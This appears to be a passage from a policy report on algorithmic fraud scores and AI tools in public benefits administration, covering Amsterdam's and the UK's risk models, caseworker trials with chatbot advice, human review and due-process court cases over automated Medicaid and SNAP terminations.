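Three of the measures favor Dutch applicants, but a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that reviewers judged about 47 percent of the Dutch applications in these data and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones to merit investigation. Because these rates differ, a model that makes mistakes cannot treat both groups equally on all four measures. If it flagged the same share of each group, and the same share of those flags were wrong, it would wrongly flag the same number of people per 100 applicants in each. But the non-Dutch group has fewer applicants who did not merit investigation, so each of them would be more likely to be wrongly flagged.

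The city chose to equalise the third measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It reweighted the training cases so that positives counted for more if they came from people with Western nationalities and less if they came from people with non-Western nationalities. It weighted negatives the opposite way. For example, if 40 of 100 Western and 60 of 100 non-Western cases are positive, weights of 1.25 and 0.83 for the positives, swapped for the negatives, make each group half positive. Before the change, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. Afterwards the two groups' shares were nearly equal, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

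Before the pilot, the City of Amsterdam wrote in its public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also wrote that the model could choose cases to investigate better than a staff member. From June to August 2023 the city ran the model on all incoming applications. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that one would find something barely changed. In late November the city announced it was shelving the model.

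The pilot produced too many investigations because the cutoff came from data with far more positives than the live applications. A higher cutoff would have led to fewer investigations. The reversal in bias is harder to explain, and may have come from a change in who applied, the reweighting, or chance in a three-month trial. In earlier data, caseworkers choosing by hand had also wrongly investigated women and Dutch applicants more often. Because the model entirely replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, the city could not tell whether they would have done better with the same applications.

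### The UK's Universal Credit advances model

Britain still uses a risk model for advances on Universal Credit, its main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants can request an advance while they wait for their first payment, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25. The model, trained on the outcomes of earlier requests, estimates the probability that each new one is fraudulent, and an employee decides the high-risk cases. According to DWP's public register entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee receives no score and is not told that the model made the referral. Some low-risk requests go into the same queue. This arrangement is a good protection against automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking.

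DWP's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares groups by how often the model referred them and how often staff then refused them the advance. A figure of 2 means twice the comparison group's rate.

| Group (comparison group) | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 |
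| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP considers the model to be working well when the two figures move in the same direction. It accepted that they do not for older claimants and non-UK nationals and promised to retrain the model, but still concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination. It argued, among other things, that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a group can attract referrals because criminals imitate its members.

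The result looks worse on the measure Amsterdam chose. Non-UK nationals were referred more than twice as often as UK nationals, with about the same accuracy, so their innocent requests also reached an investigator at more than twice the rate. Wrong referrals were more than 2.8 times as common for people aged 55 to 65 as for the comparison group. The figures for people aged 66 and over are more extreme, but that group makes up only 0.1 percent of the data.

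Nationality is apparently not among the model's inputs. The IMA, the UK's watchdog for EU citizens' rights, looked into the model after hearing concerns about discrimination and suspended payments. It closed the matter in August 2026 after DWP showed it classified information, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). But a model that doesn't use nationality can still refer non-UK nationals more often through other features, so this assurance doesn't settle the broader question raised by the table.

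The assessment measured only age among the characteristics protected by equality law, because too few of the high-risk claimants had answered DWP's equality questions. An earlier internal analysis from February 2024 had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Campaigners obtained that analysis, and Computer Weekly reported its findings in *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

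### What supporters and critics can each show

The best argument for risk scores is that they spare most people a check. DWP used to require every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. Most requests no longer need an appointment, and when the model refers a request and staff approve it, the median delay is one day. DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. Random investigations would bother far more honest people for each error they found.

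A ratio is hard to interpret, however, without the rates behind it. A model triples the success rate of random selection whether it is right 3 percent of the time against 1 percent, or 90 percent against 30 percent. DWP has cited a law enforcement exemption to withhold how often it uses the model. Keeping the model's features secret may stop fraudsters from gaming them, but publishing the share of referrals that were correct would hardly help fraudsters.

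The savings are also small. In a letter to parliament, the department's top official put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). He argued that DWP's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud indirectly, but acknowledged that DWP has no programme of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. Its estimate of the losses for 2024–25 ranges from zero to £60 million.

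Critics object that past investigations bias the training data. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom have made a serious error. Investigators chose 300 people at random in the first district and found 30 errors. They chose 100 at random in the second and found 10. If the model's builders treat everyone who wasn't investigated as honest, the first district looks three times as risky. If they train only on people who were investigated, both districts have an error rate of 10 percent and the bias disappears.

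That remedy fails if investigators pick people on weaker suspicion in one district or judge the same mistake more harshly there. Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations and could not rule this out. This is less of a problem for the SNAP scores because federal quality reviews draw their cases at random, although the reviewers can still make errors.

According to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), Rotterdam had used its welfare fraud score since 2018 but told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the score flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Caseworkers' choices need the same scrutiny, because if an agency drops its score, caseworkers again choose whom to investigate, and their errors may never have been measured.

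### What a fair comparison would need

Amsterdam could have learned much more from its pilot by dividing incoming applications at random into three groups. The model would choose whom to investigate in the first group, caseworkers in the second and a lottery in the third, with the same number of investigations in each. The investigators would not know how a case had been chosen. Only the lottery would show how common errors are among all applicants, since people passed over by the model or caseworkers are never checked.

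The trial would also have to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from luck. If investigations found errors in 15 percent of the cases caseworkers chose and 20 percent of those the model chose, the city would need about 900 investigations per method to have a good chance of doing so. It would need more to compare mistakes between men and women, or between nationalities.

The trial's result depends on how the city defines success. Some benefits are refused only on procedural grounds, so the trial should count errors that survive an appeal, along with their size. It should also count underpayments, which a fraud score isn't designed to find. For people wrongly selected, the city should record how many days they went without money and which documents they had to provide, and compare groups using a fairness measure chosen before the results are in.

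Such a trial would have shown whether the Dutch tax office's model selected parents to investigate better than its staff did. But the results would have been meaningless while the all-or-nothing rule applied, because selecting a parent who had made a €400 mistake would have counted as a success for either method.

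## AI models in eligibility work and the role of human review

A risk score ranks cases for someone else to examine. Most of the AI tools that states are adding in 2026 instead read documents, search medical claims, answer the public's questions or advise caseworkers. Few of them have the authority to end anyone's coverage, but a mistake by any of them can trigger letters and deadlines that lead to people losing it.

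### What agencies use and plan

In a KFF survey of the states between January and March 2026, six of the 43 that must enforce the Medicaid work requirement (counting the District of Columbia) planned to use AI for it: Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma. Another 21 had not decided. Five of the six wanted AI to process documents and improve data matching, and four wanted it to support eligibility staff. Maryland and New Mexico planned to have it search medical claims for diagnosis or treatment codes showing that someone is medically frail and therefore exempt, according to KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements*. Arkansas, Missouri and Oklahoma planned to let AI interact directly with enrollees to help them find and upload the right documents.

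Some of these plans have probably changed. Pradhan and Liss (2026) reported in *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* that the federal rule of June 2026 upended months of work on state computer systems. AI use has also spread beyond the work requirement. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reported that some states were introducing chatbots for Medicaid questions and that Florida's legislators had included an AI system for checking SNAP eligibility in the 2027 budget. New Hampshire was working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information for unemployment insurance claims.

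The federal government offers states the Emmy App, which collects data and documents from applicants and enrollees. CMS's *Eligibility made easy* describes it as optional open-source software and does not call it AI. As of July 2026, the team behind it was working with nine states and the District of Columbia. The team was also helping states connect to two new federal data sources, on college enrollment and veterans' disabilities. Both could reduce paperwork, since students and disabled veterans would no longer have to prove what federal records already show.

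Private vendors are also offering states discounts and free licenses, which Medicaid's director, Dan Brillman, valued at $600 million at a briefing covered by Citizen Portal, a website that reports on government meetings. Most states are keeping their current vendors because choosing new ones takes too long. Officials in KFF's focus groups worried that many of the new products were untested. One state also pointed out that the products were unlikely to supply data on the people it expected to have the most trouble verifying: gig workers, people who are medically frail and people without homes.

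### How a mistake can end someone's coverage

Suppose the invented state with 100,000 renewals uses AI to read the documents that people send in. It asked 21,000 eligible people for documents, and 15,750 replied. If the software wrongly rejects 2 percent of those replies, 315 people get a second letter, and if a quarter of them don't answer, about 79 lose coverage. If the software wrongly rejects 10 percent and a quarter still don't answer, about 394 people lose coverage.

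Software can reject an enrollee's documents because a photo is blurred or because it misreads them. For example, a woman who earns $300 every two weeks makes at least $600 a month, enough to meet the $580 income test. If the software treats one pay stub as a month's pay, she appears to fall far short. If the state sent rejected documents to a worker instead of back to the enrollee, the same error rate would take up some staff time, but almost nobody would lose coverage because of it.

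An exemption can go unnoticed even if the software reads every record perfectly. Officials in KFF's focus groups expected to have no claims data for new applicants, and probably none for new enrollees at their first six-month renewal. For example, a man with severe arthritis who has been uninsured for years might get Medicaid on June 1, 2027, with his renewal opening around October 1. If he first sees a specialist in September and the clinic bills the state in October, the software will find no claims when it searches his file.

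The software correctly finds no qualifying code in the file, but the man is still too ill to work. The next step depends on whether the system records the result as "not exempt" or "unknown". The June rule lets people attest to their own frailty during 2027, but at least six states are demanding documents from the start, according to Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026). In those states, a man who could not afford a doctor until recently may need a doctor's note within weeks.

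A chatbot can harm people even if it has no access to their case files. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* warns that chatbots frustrate people when their information is out of date or they cannot handle personal circumstances, such as a change in income. The work requirement involves both new rules and many unusual circumstances. Someone who earns $590 for 40 hours' work might ask whether she has enough hours. A chatbot that has information about the 80-hour rule but not the income test will tell her no, even though her income qualifies her, and she may not return the form.

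The state will then record a procedural denial, and nobody will know that its own chatbot caused it unless the state keeps the conversation and links it to her case. Depending on its quality, a chatbot could correct or confirm the kind of misunderstanding that kept some Arkansans from reporting.

A chatbot may also favor some users over others. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) compares how often a model tells different groups that they are eligible, using the same 100 questions about government benefits. A state could run a similar test on its own chatbot before the public uses it.

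Finally, a caseworker may accept a wrong suggestion from an AI assistant. If she asks whether a cash gift counts as income and gets the wrong answer, she may enter the error into the case under her own name. How often this happens depends on the assistant's accuracy and how often workers notice its mistakes.

### How accurate the tools are

Many published scores come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier test in which standard systems that look up legal texts before answering correctly answered 70 percent of yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law, compared with about half for guessing. The strongest models now apply clear rules far better, as the British citizenship test described earlier showed, though small, cheap models can still fail badly.

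Tests also tend to be easier than real use. Nava PBC, a company that makes software for public benefits, built a chatbot for caseworkers at nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles that draws on sources people have vetted and cites them. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested it on SNAP questions based on the errors that federal reviewers often find. It got 85 percent right in multiple-choice form, but only 76 percent of the 89 questions it had to answer in its own words. Clients' questions don't come with a list of possible answers, so the lower figure is probably closer to what a caseworker would have seen at the time.

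### What caseworkers do with right and wrong advice

The same researchers ran a randomized trial with 125 of these nonprofit caseworkers between May and July 2025. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California. Thirty-one worked alone and got 49 percent right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to every question. The suggestions were real output from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the researchers chose how many would be wrong, so their accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 percent.

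Caseworkers who saw suggestions from the least accurate chatbots (53 to 73 percent accurate) scored 8 percentage points higher than those working alone, and those who saw suggestions from the most accurate ones (96 to 100 percent) scored 27 points higher. These averages don't show the effect of a wrong suggestion separately. The table covers the 35 questions for which the researchers had both a correct and a wrong suggestion. It groups them by how well caseworkers did on them alone and shows the share of correct answers.

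| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On easy questions, wrong suggestions hurt caseworkers' performance much more than correct ones helped. By these figures, a chatbot must be right about 81 percent of the time on easy questions before it helps caseworkers, but only about 17 percent of the time on hard ones. The estimate for easy questions is rough because it is based on only four questions. Still, the difference suggests that an assistant is most useful for unusual cases and riskiest for routine ones, which make up most of the work.

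The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04, and caseworkers reported following about 70 percent of its suggestions regardless of its quality. Some therefore accepted errors they would not have made alone (automation bias), while others rejected help they needed. Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65 percent of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues consider caseworkers' failure to use good advice the larger problem as chatbots improve.

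The caseworkers in the study help people apply for many programmes but don't decide cases. State eligibility workers know SNAP better and can look up the rules, while the researchers asked participants not to look them up. About 37 percent of participants also failed an attention check, though tired state workers might fail it too. The researchers set the accuracy of the suggestions themselves, so the results don't depend on the age of the model. A newer model will give fewer wrong suggestions, but there is no obvious reason caseworkers would be better at spotting the ones that remain.

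The trial also supplied the suggestions automatically. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that in a 14-week live pilot of the Nava chatbot, caseworkers had to think to ask the chatbot, and their use of it tended to decline.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Colorado in which eight unemployment insurance adjudicators handled past claims from people who had quit their jobs. In alternate weeks, an AI model suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for the worker and the employer. Six of the state's quality reviewers then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

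All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and it did not make the questionnaires better overall. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires the state had originally sent, by 54 percent to 31. They also preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56 percent to 26. With only the first comparison, the state might have declared the tool a success.

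During the trial, the adjudicators had no backlog and saw all the facts of a claim in one place. They may also have been more skilled than average, or more careful because they knew they were in a trial. Magesh and colleagues could not separate these explanations, but if the lack of a backlog mattered, some of what agencies hope to get from AI might come from giving staff more time. The tool did seem to bring two adjudicators up to the others' level, and both said it often raised topics they had missed.

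The model was a small one, Llama-3 8B, because claims data could not leave the state's secure computers. Adjudicators saved little time, partly because they had to edit the drafts of complicated cases. A stronger model might have done better, but adjudicators would still have had to read its drafts.

### How better reading spares people paperwork

The same tools can also keep people insured. Suppose software in the invented state finds proof of eligibility, perhaps in scanned pay stubs from a SNAP file or a doctor's notes, for 5,000 of the 21,000 eligible people whom ordinary matching missed. The state then asks only the other 16,000 for documents. A quarter don't answer, so 4,000 lose coverage instead of 5,250. The 1,250 people who keep coverage as a result far outnumber the 79 who would lose it if the software also wrongly rejected 2 percent of the documents sent in.

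Mello and Nagireddy, whose article Stanford Health Policy summarizes, expect AI to do well at tasks such as checking a county's unemployment rate or finding a figure in a scanned pay stub or handwritten clinical notes. It can also flag uncertain cases for a person to review. They argue that AI used this way could approve straightforward cases in bulk and leave staff more time for the rest. They consider medical frailty a riskier task because the rule requires a judgment about whether a condition significantly impairs someone's ability to work.

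The gain depends on the proof existing somewhere, so the 5,000 may be optimistic. Some approvals will also be wrong. If the software wrongly confirmed 200 of the 5,000 ineligible people, six more months of coverage at about $10,000 a year each would cost the public $1 million. That is $800 for each of the 1,250 eligible people kept insured, and taxpayers will disagree about whether it is worth paying.

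Software can also find problems with documents while the enrollee is still at the screen. If it detects that page two of a bank statement is missing, the enrollee can photograph it right away instead of learning about it from a letter two weeks later. Such immediate checks are the most promising use of the direct contact that Arkansas, Missouri and Oklahoma plan, as long as people can submit their papers anyway when they think the software is wrong.

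### Who sets the cutoff

Many of these tools attach a probability to their results. Software might estimate a 90 percent chance that a pay stub and a claims history show that a person qualifies. Someone must decide how high that probability has to be before the state accepts the result without asking the person for more information.

A simplified calculation shows what the choice involves. Let p be the probability that the person qualifies, A the cost of renewing someone who doesn't, D the harm when an eligible person loses coverage, and r the share of eligible people who don't answer a letter. Renewing without asking is a mistake if the person is ineligible, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. Asking is a mistake if the person is eligible and doesn't answer, so its expected cost is prD. Renewing without asking is therefore better when

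p > A / (A + rD)

If the state considers both mistakes equally bad and a quarter of eligible people don't answer, the cutoff is 80 percent. At the same response rate, the cutoff falls to 67 percent if the state considers a wrongful loss of coverage twice as bad as the other mistake, and rises to 95 percent if the state considers it only a fifth as bad. The cutoff is also 95 percent if both mistakes are equally bad but only 5 percent of eligible people don't answer. A strict cutoff can therefore reflect either little concern about wrongful loss of coverage or a good system for reaching people. An agency has reason to set a looser cutoff if many eligible people don't answer its mail.

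The formula leaves out the effort of answering a letter and assumes that letters catch everyone who is ineligible. Correcting either would lower the cutoff further. A state could not lawfully renew people on a probability alone, because the June rule requires evidence that auditors can check. But deciding whether to trust a document reader or a match involves the same trade-off.

The federal error penalty applies to wrongful approvals but not to wrongful denials, and officials in KFF's focus groups said they were taking the penalties into account as they programmed their systems. If state officials don't choose a cutoff, their contractor's default becomes the state's policy, possibly without anyone noticing. Sixteen of the 30 states that told KFF they would use existing vendors named Deloitte, so its default could affect people in many states.

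### What makes human review meaningful

Agencies often respond to concerns about these tools by promising that a person will make the final decision. That review is meaningful only if the reviewer has time to examine the case, information beyond the tool's output, and authority to overrule it.

In several of the failures described earlier, a human reviewer lacked the information, authority or understanding needed to question the computer's result. Walter Barry's caseworker in Michigan had no information beyond the faulty database, and the Australian officer who raised Deanna Amato's debt had instructions to accept the average. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut Medicaid home care hours for thousands of residents. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked. Staff who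 don't know why the computer reduced someone's hours have little basis for overruling it.

In the Los Angeles trial, caseworkers who would have answered an easy question correctly often changed their minds when they saw a wrong suggestion, a pattern known as automation bias. An agency could have workers record their own answer to a routine question before seeing the suggestion, and offer immediate help only on rare and difficult questions. Showing the policy passage behind each suggestion might also help, because workers could check it, but Gosciak and colleagues were still testing whether citations make caseworkers more accurate. In earlier research, general warnings about a chatbot's limits have had little effect, and they may also discourage people from taking good advice.

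Suppose the invented state's 100,000 renewals all fall in one month, and it wants a person to review each of the 10,250 planned terminations. If a careful review, including a phone call, takes 30 minutes and each worker has 120 hours a month for casework, the state needs about 43 workers. If it assigns five, each case gets three and a half minutes, which is enough to confirm that the file contains a letter and no reply, but not to reach the person.

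Agencies are often short of staff for the work they already have. Missouri, one of the states planning to let AI deal with enrollees, had 200 to 300 people dividing their time between SNAP calls and other tasks. It estimated that it needed more than 400 working only on calls to answer most of them within two minutes. Daw and colleagues modeled the state's call centers and estimated that, without more staff, it would have to make calls 75 percent shorter or renew people once a year instead of every six months. The Medicaid work requirement instead doubles the number of renewals for adults in the expansion group. Only 14 states told KFF they planned to increase eligibility staff capacity, while nine had no such plans and 20 had not decided.

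Supporters expect AI to free time for careful review, and it may, especially if it approves simple cases without staff involvement. But the Colorado adjudicators saved almost no time, and the Los Angeles caseworkers took 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without. If a state cuts staff because it expects the software to save time, its reviewers may have less time per case than before.

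Having people review only the denials, as many states will want to do, is a sensible first step because denials do the most harm to individuals and are far fewer than approvals. But when someone is denied for missing information, rereading the file cannot show whether the person still qualified. Nebraska's staff reviewed work-requirement denials several times each, and most of the denials they reviewed were for missing information.

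A reviewer who sees only denials also cannot see patterns in the software's errors. Suppose the software rejects 12 percent of pay stubs from one payroll company and 2 percent from all others. Each rejected stub may look like a bad scan, and the reviewer can spot the problem only if she knows how many of that company's stubs the software accepted. She will also not see people who were wrongly approved or who did not apply because of a chatbot's answers. Adding 500 randomly chosen approvals to the 10,250 denials would increase her team's work by about 5 percent and let the team compare denials with approvals.

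Amanda Renteria, the head of Code for America, suggested to Axios that agencies also watch for sharp drops in eligibility, which can reveal a fault that isn't visible in any single file. That would probably catch software that rejected most of the documents it received, but not software that rejected 2 percent, because the 79 people who lost coverage would not stand out among more than 10,000 other terminations.

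## Notice, reasons and the right to appeal

When an agency's own review misses a mistake, the person who lost the benefit has to catch it. American law entitles that person to a written notice with reasons and to a hearing. The constitutional basis for both is a 1970 decision about welfare payments in New York City.

### What the Constitution requires

In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court held that New York City could not stop someone's cash assistance without first offering them a hearing. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take a person's property without due process of law, and the Court treated benefits as a kind of property when the law entitles someone to them. The city already let people contest a termination afterwards, but the Court thought that was too late for someone with nothing else to live on. It required timely notice with detailed reasons, a chance to speak and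 to question adverse witnesses, and an impartial official who bases the decision only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government stop George Eldridge's disability benefits first and hold the hearing later. It weighed three factors that courts still use. The first is what the person stands to lose. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk. The third is the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. All three went against Eldridge. His benefits did not depend on financial need, his case turned mainly on doctors' reports, and a hearing before every termination would have been expensive.

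Suppose software ends David's Medicaid because the wage file shows $1,950 a month. He is poor by definition, like the families in *Goldberg*, so he could lose a great deal. The wage file is months old, and in the invented state 5,250 of 10,250 terminations were wrong. These facts weaken any argument by the state that a hearing would add little because his case, like Eldridge's, depends on documents. The cheapest safeguard would be to print the $1,950 on the notice, because David would see at once that the state had counted his overtime.

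Automation changes the third factor most. Each hearing costs roughly the same, but a state pays only once to reprogram its system to add a few figures to its notices. If the reprogramming cost $500,000 and the state sent 10,250 termination notices a year, the change would cost about $49 per notice in the first year and almost nothing afterwards. Automating more decisions spreads that cost over more notices, which weakens a state's argument that it cannot afford to explain them.

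### Keeping benefits during an appeal

Federal Medicaid rules adopt the *Goldberg* standards, so David keeps his coverage during an appeal if he requests a hearing in time. Suppose the state mails his notice on Friday, November 19, 2027, and his coverage ends on November 30. If the letter arrives on the 23rd, he has a week that includes Thanksgiving to request a hearing and stay insured. He may still be able to request a hearing until February 17, 90 days after the mailing, but if he waits past November he will be uninsured in the meantime. The agency then normally has up to 90 days to decide.

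Keeping coverage during an appeal is also risky, because if David loses, the state may try to recover the cost of the care he received while he waited. The rule discourages people from appealing just to gain a few months of insurance, but it also means that people who cannot tell from the notice whether the state is right have to decide whether to take that risk.

SNAP offers less protection at renewal. A household that appeals a cut during its approved period can keep its benefits, but only until that period ends. The San Francisco families who missed a renewal interview would have had no benefits to continue while they appealed.

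### Formulas that cut home care in Idaho and Arkansas

One of the best-known cases concerns how much care people received, not whether they were eligible. Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set a yearly budget for the care of each adult with a developmental disability. After a change in 2011, many budgets fell, and the notices gave people no usable explanation. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

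In the class action *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge ruled in 2016 that Idaho's budget formula was so unreliable that using it violated due process. The state had discarded much of its historical data as unusable before building the formula, and had not properly tested the results since. The judge also found the state's notices inadequate. Under a 2017 settlement, Idaho agreed to develop a new method with the people affected and to protect their budgets in the meantime.

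In 2016, Arkansas replaced its nurses' judgment about home care hours with an algorithm that state staff could not explain. The plaintiffs in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* won on a narrower point than the Idaho plaintiffs. State law required the agency to tell the public about a new rule before adopting it, and the agency's announcement had not made clear that an algorithm would set people's hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system in 2017, and the trial judge barred its use in 2018. The state later adopted a different assessment.

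Litigation in Arkansas also exposed errors that nobody could have found from a notice. The software had left out problems related to diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. A person who appealed a cut could describe her needs to a hearing officer, but neither would have known to look for a coding mistake.

### Tennessee's eligibility system

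*A.M.C. v. Smith* concerned eligibility for TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme. The state had moved its cases to a new computer system built by Deloitte. The system sometimes loaded the wrong data, assigned people to the wrong households and ended coverage without considering every eligibility category a person might fit. Its notices gave vague or incorrect reasons. The state could refuse a hearing to people who had not identified a factual dispute it considered valid, which is hard to do when the notice doesn't include the facts.

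In August 2024 a federal judge ruled after a trial that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the Constitution and the Americans with Disabilities Act. He wrote that getting coverage the law guarantees should not require "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering". He left much of the remedy for later proceedings.

### Florida's termination notices

The most recent appeals court ruling is in a Florida case. For 35 years the state has used one mainframe computer both to decide eligibility and to write termination notices, according to the State of Florida's *Motion to Stay Injunction Pending Appeal* (2026). When reviews resumed after the pandemic, the state rechecked the eligibility of more than four million people in a year. Parents whose families had lost coverage for having too much income sued in August 2023.

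The trial judge, Marcia Morales Howard, ruled in January 2026 that the notices violated due process. The plaintiffs' lawyers describe her findings in Avery, DeBriere and colleagues' *Case Explainer* (2026). Sections about different kinds of coverage all had the heading "Medicaid", so a mother could not tell which of her children was losing coverage. The notices left out the household size, income and income limit that the state had used.

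A parent could hardly have worked these out alone. *Chianne D. v. Harris* (2026), Howard's 273-page ruling, describes the calculation. A worker subtracts one allowance from the family's countable income and compares the result with a limit in a table. If the result is too high, the worker subtracts a second allowance and compares again. For example, a family might have countable income of $4,000 a month, a table limit of $3,700, and allowances of $200 and $114. Subtracting the first allowance leaves $3,800, which is over the limit, but subtracting the second leaves $3,686, which is under it.

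The true limit is $4,014, so the family is eligible, but anyone who found the table online would see $3,700 and conclude that it was not. When Howard asked one of the state's policy experts why the table could not show the true limit, the expert could not give a reason. The table's "Family Size" column also showed not the actual size of the family but the number of people the state counted, which depends largely on who claims whom for tax purposes.

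These details led to mistakes. One family learned from a medical provider that their one-year-old, A.V., was losing Medicaid. They did not understand until they hired lawyers that the state might have failed to count everyone in the household. After the suit began, the state ended A.V.'s coverage again because of the same error. Kimber Taylor, who had just had a baby, received a notice that gave no reason. She and her son were protected regardless of her income, but the call center told her she earned too much, and she ran up medical bills as a result.

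In its *Initial Brief* (2026), the State of Florida argued that due process does not require a notice to contain findings or calculations about a particular case. It reasoned that the public is presumed to know the law and that people could get the facts from the call center or a local office. But the call center blocked 54 percent of calls, and waits often exceeded an hour. The argument would be reasonable if the call center worked, since few people want pages of arithmetic in a letter and a short notice with a good phone line might serve them better. Howard also objected to making people obtain adequate notice for themselves.

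The judge's order barred Florida from ending coverage for excess income until it fixed its notices. The notices must now state the decision, the people it applies to, the household size, the countable income, the eligibility group and the income limit. The state also had to write to people who had already lost coverage and explain how to seek a hearing, reinstatement while they waited for it, and payment of old bills.

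The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused to suspend the order, and on November 4, 2026, it upheld the ruling (Venkatasubban, 2026, *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*). By then the state had rewritten the notices. Venkatasubban found in *Florida said it couldn't fix confusing Medicaid notices* (2026) that the state had called the repair impossible but made it within months under a court order. This weakens the usual argument that old computers make better notices too expensive.

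### Missouri's interview line

A clear notice does not help people who cannot complete the steps it lists. Missouri required SNAP applicants to call the state for an interview and automatically denied their applications if they had not had one after 30 days. Kansas City public radio station KCUR (2024) reported that in late 2023 the average wait on the interview line was over an hour, and around half of all SNAP denials were for missing the interview. One plaintiff called ten times in three days.

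In *Holmes v. Knodell*, Judge Douglas Harpool ruled in May 2024 that Missouri had violated federal SNAP law and the Americans with Disabilities Act. He wrote that the denials were "not based on the applicant's eligibility but on the inadequacies" of the state's process. He ordered monthly reports, which showed little improvement. In March 2025, callers to the interview line waited 49 minutes on average, and the system automatically ended more than 50,000 calls, according to *Missouri is still illegally denying food assistance despite court order*, by the National Center for Law and Economic Justice, one of the groups that brought the suit.

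That May, Harpool ordered the state to comply with the SNAP Act, the disability law and the Due Process Clause. The order's targets included waits of no more than 20 minutes and a 20 percent cap on rejections for missed interviews, according to the center's *Federal Court Orders Missouri to Take Remedial Action to Improve SNAP Program*. Missouri asked the Eighth Circuit to overturn both orders. Pi and colleagues advise people who challenge automated systems to treat carrying out a ruling as a separate stage that needs continued pressure, and Missouri's case is a good example of why.

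### How a queue can produce arbitrary denials

Daw, Pache and Zhou built their model of overloaded call centers on data from the Missouri case. Agencies usually plan staffing with a standard formula called Erlang-A, which assumes that callers who hang up never call back, but people who need food are likely to call again. In the model, a caller who hangs up may try again within hours or days, or give up for good. A completed call may end with the household enrolled, or with a request for documents that leads to another call. Enrolled households call again at each renewal until they leave the program.

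When the center is overloaded and the flow of calls has settled down, their equations reduce to a simple balance:

households lost per day = λ − cm/N

Here λ is the number of new households that start calling each day, c is the number of staff, and m is the number of interviews one worker successfully completes in a day. N is the number of successful interviews a household needs during its whole time on SNAP.

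Suppose 50 workers each complete ten interviews a day, or 500 together. A household that stays for two years and renews every six months needs five interviews, so the center can serve 100 new households a day. If 160 start calling each day, 60 of them will eventually give up. Ten more workers would reduce that number to 40. If the state renewed people once a year instead, each household would need three interviews, and the same 50 workers could serve all 160.

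This balance leaves out repeat calls, which make the queue much longer. One Missouri center received about 2,930 calls a day, and the model estimates that only about 620 came from new callers. Most of the rest came from people trying again, sending follow-up information or renewing. Callers who reached a worker had typically waited almost two hours. The center had 52 staff. Bringing the average wait below a minute would take 125 under the standard formula and 194 under the new model.

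At another busy center, the two methods' staffing estimates were much closer, at 203 and 217, so the standard formula is not always badly wrong. The other two of the four centers had average waits under five minutes and probably were not overloaded in the way the model assumes. The court records don't show how many callers gave up for good, so Daw and colleagues tried a range of plausible values. They consider the model better for comparing possible changes than for predicting exact waits. The model cannot estimate the chance that a particular applicant will get through within 30 days.

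Two women with the same income and the same number of children apply for food assistance on the same day. One calls on a quiet morning and is approved, while the other is cut off six times and is denied, even though no rule treats them differently and the code has no errors. This result has been called "emergent arbitrariness". Because there was no unlawful rule to strike down, unlike in Michigan's warrant case, the judge had to set targets for the whole operation.

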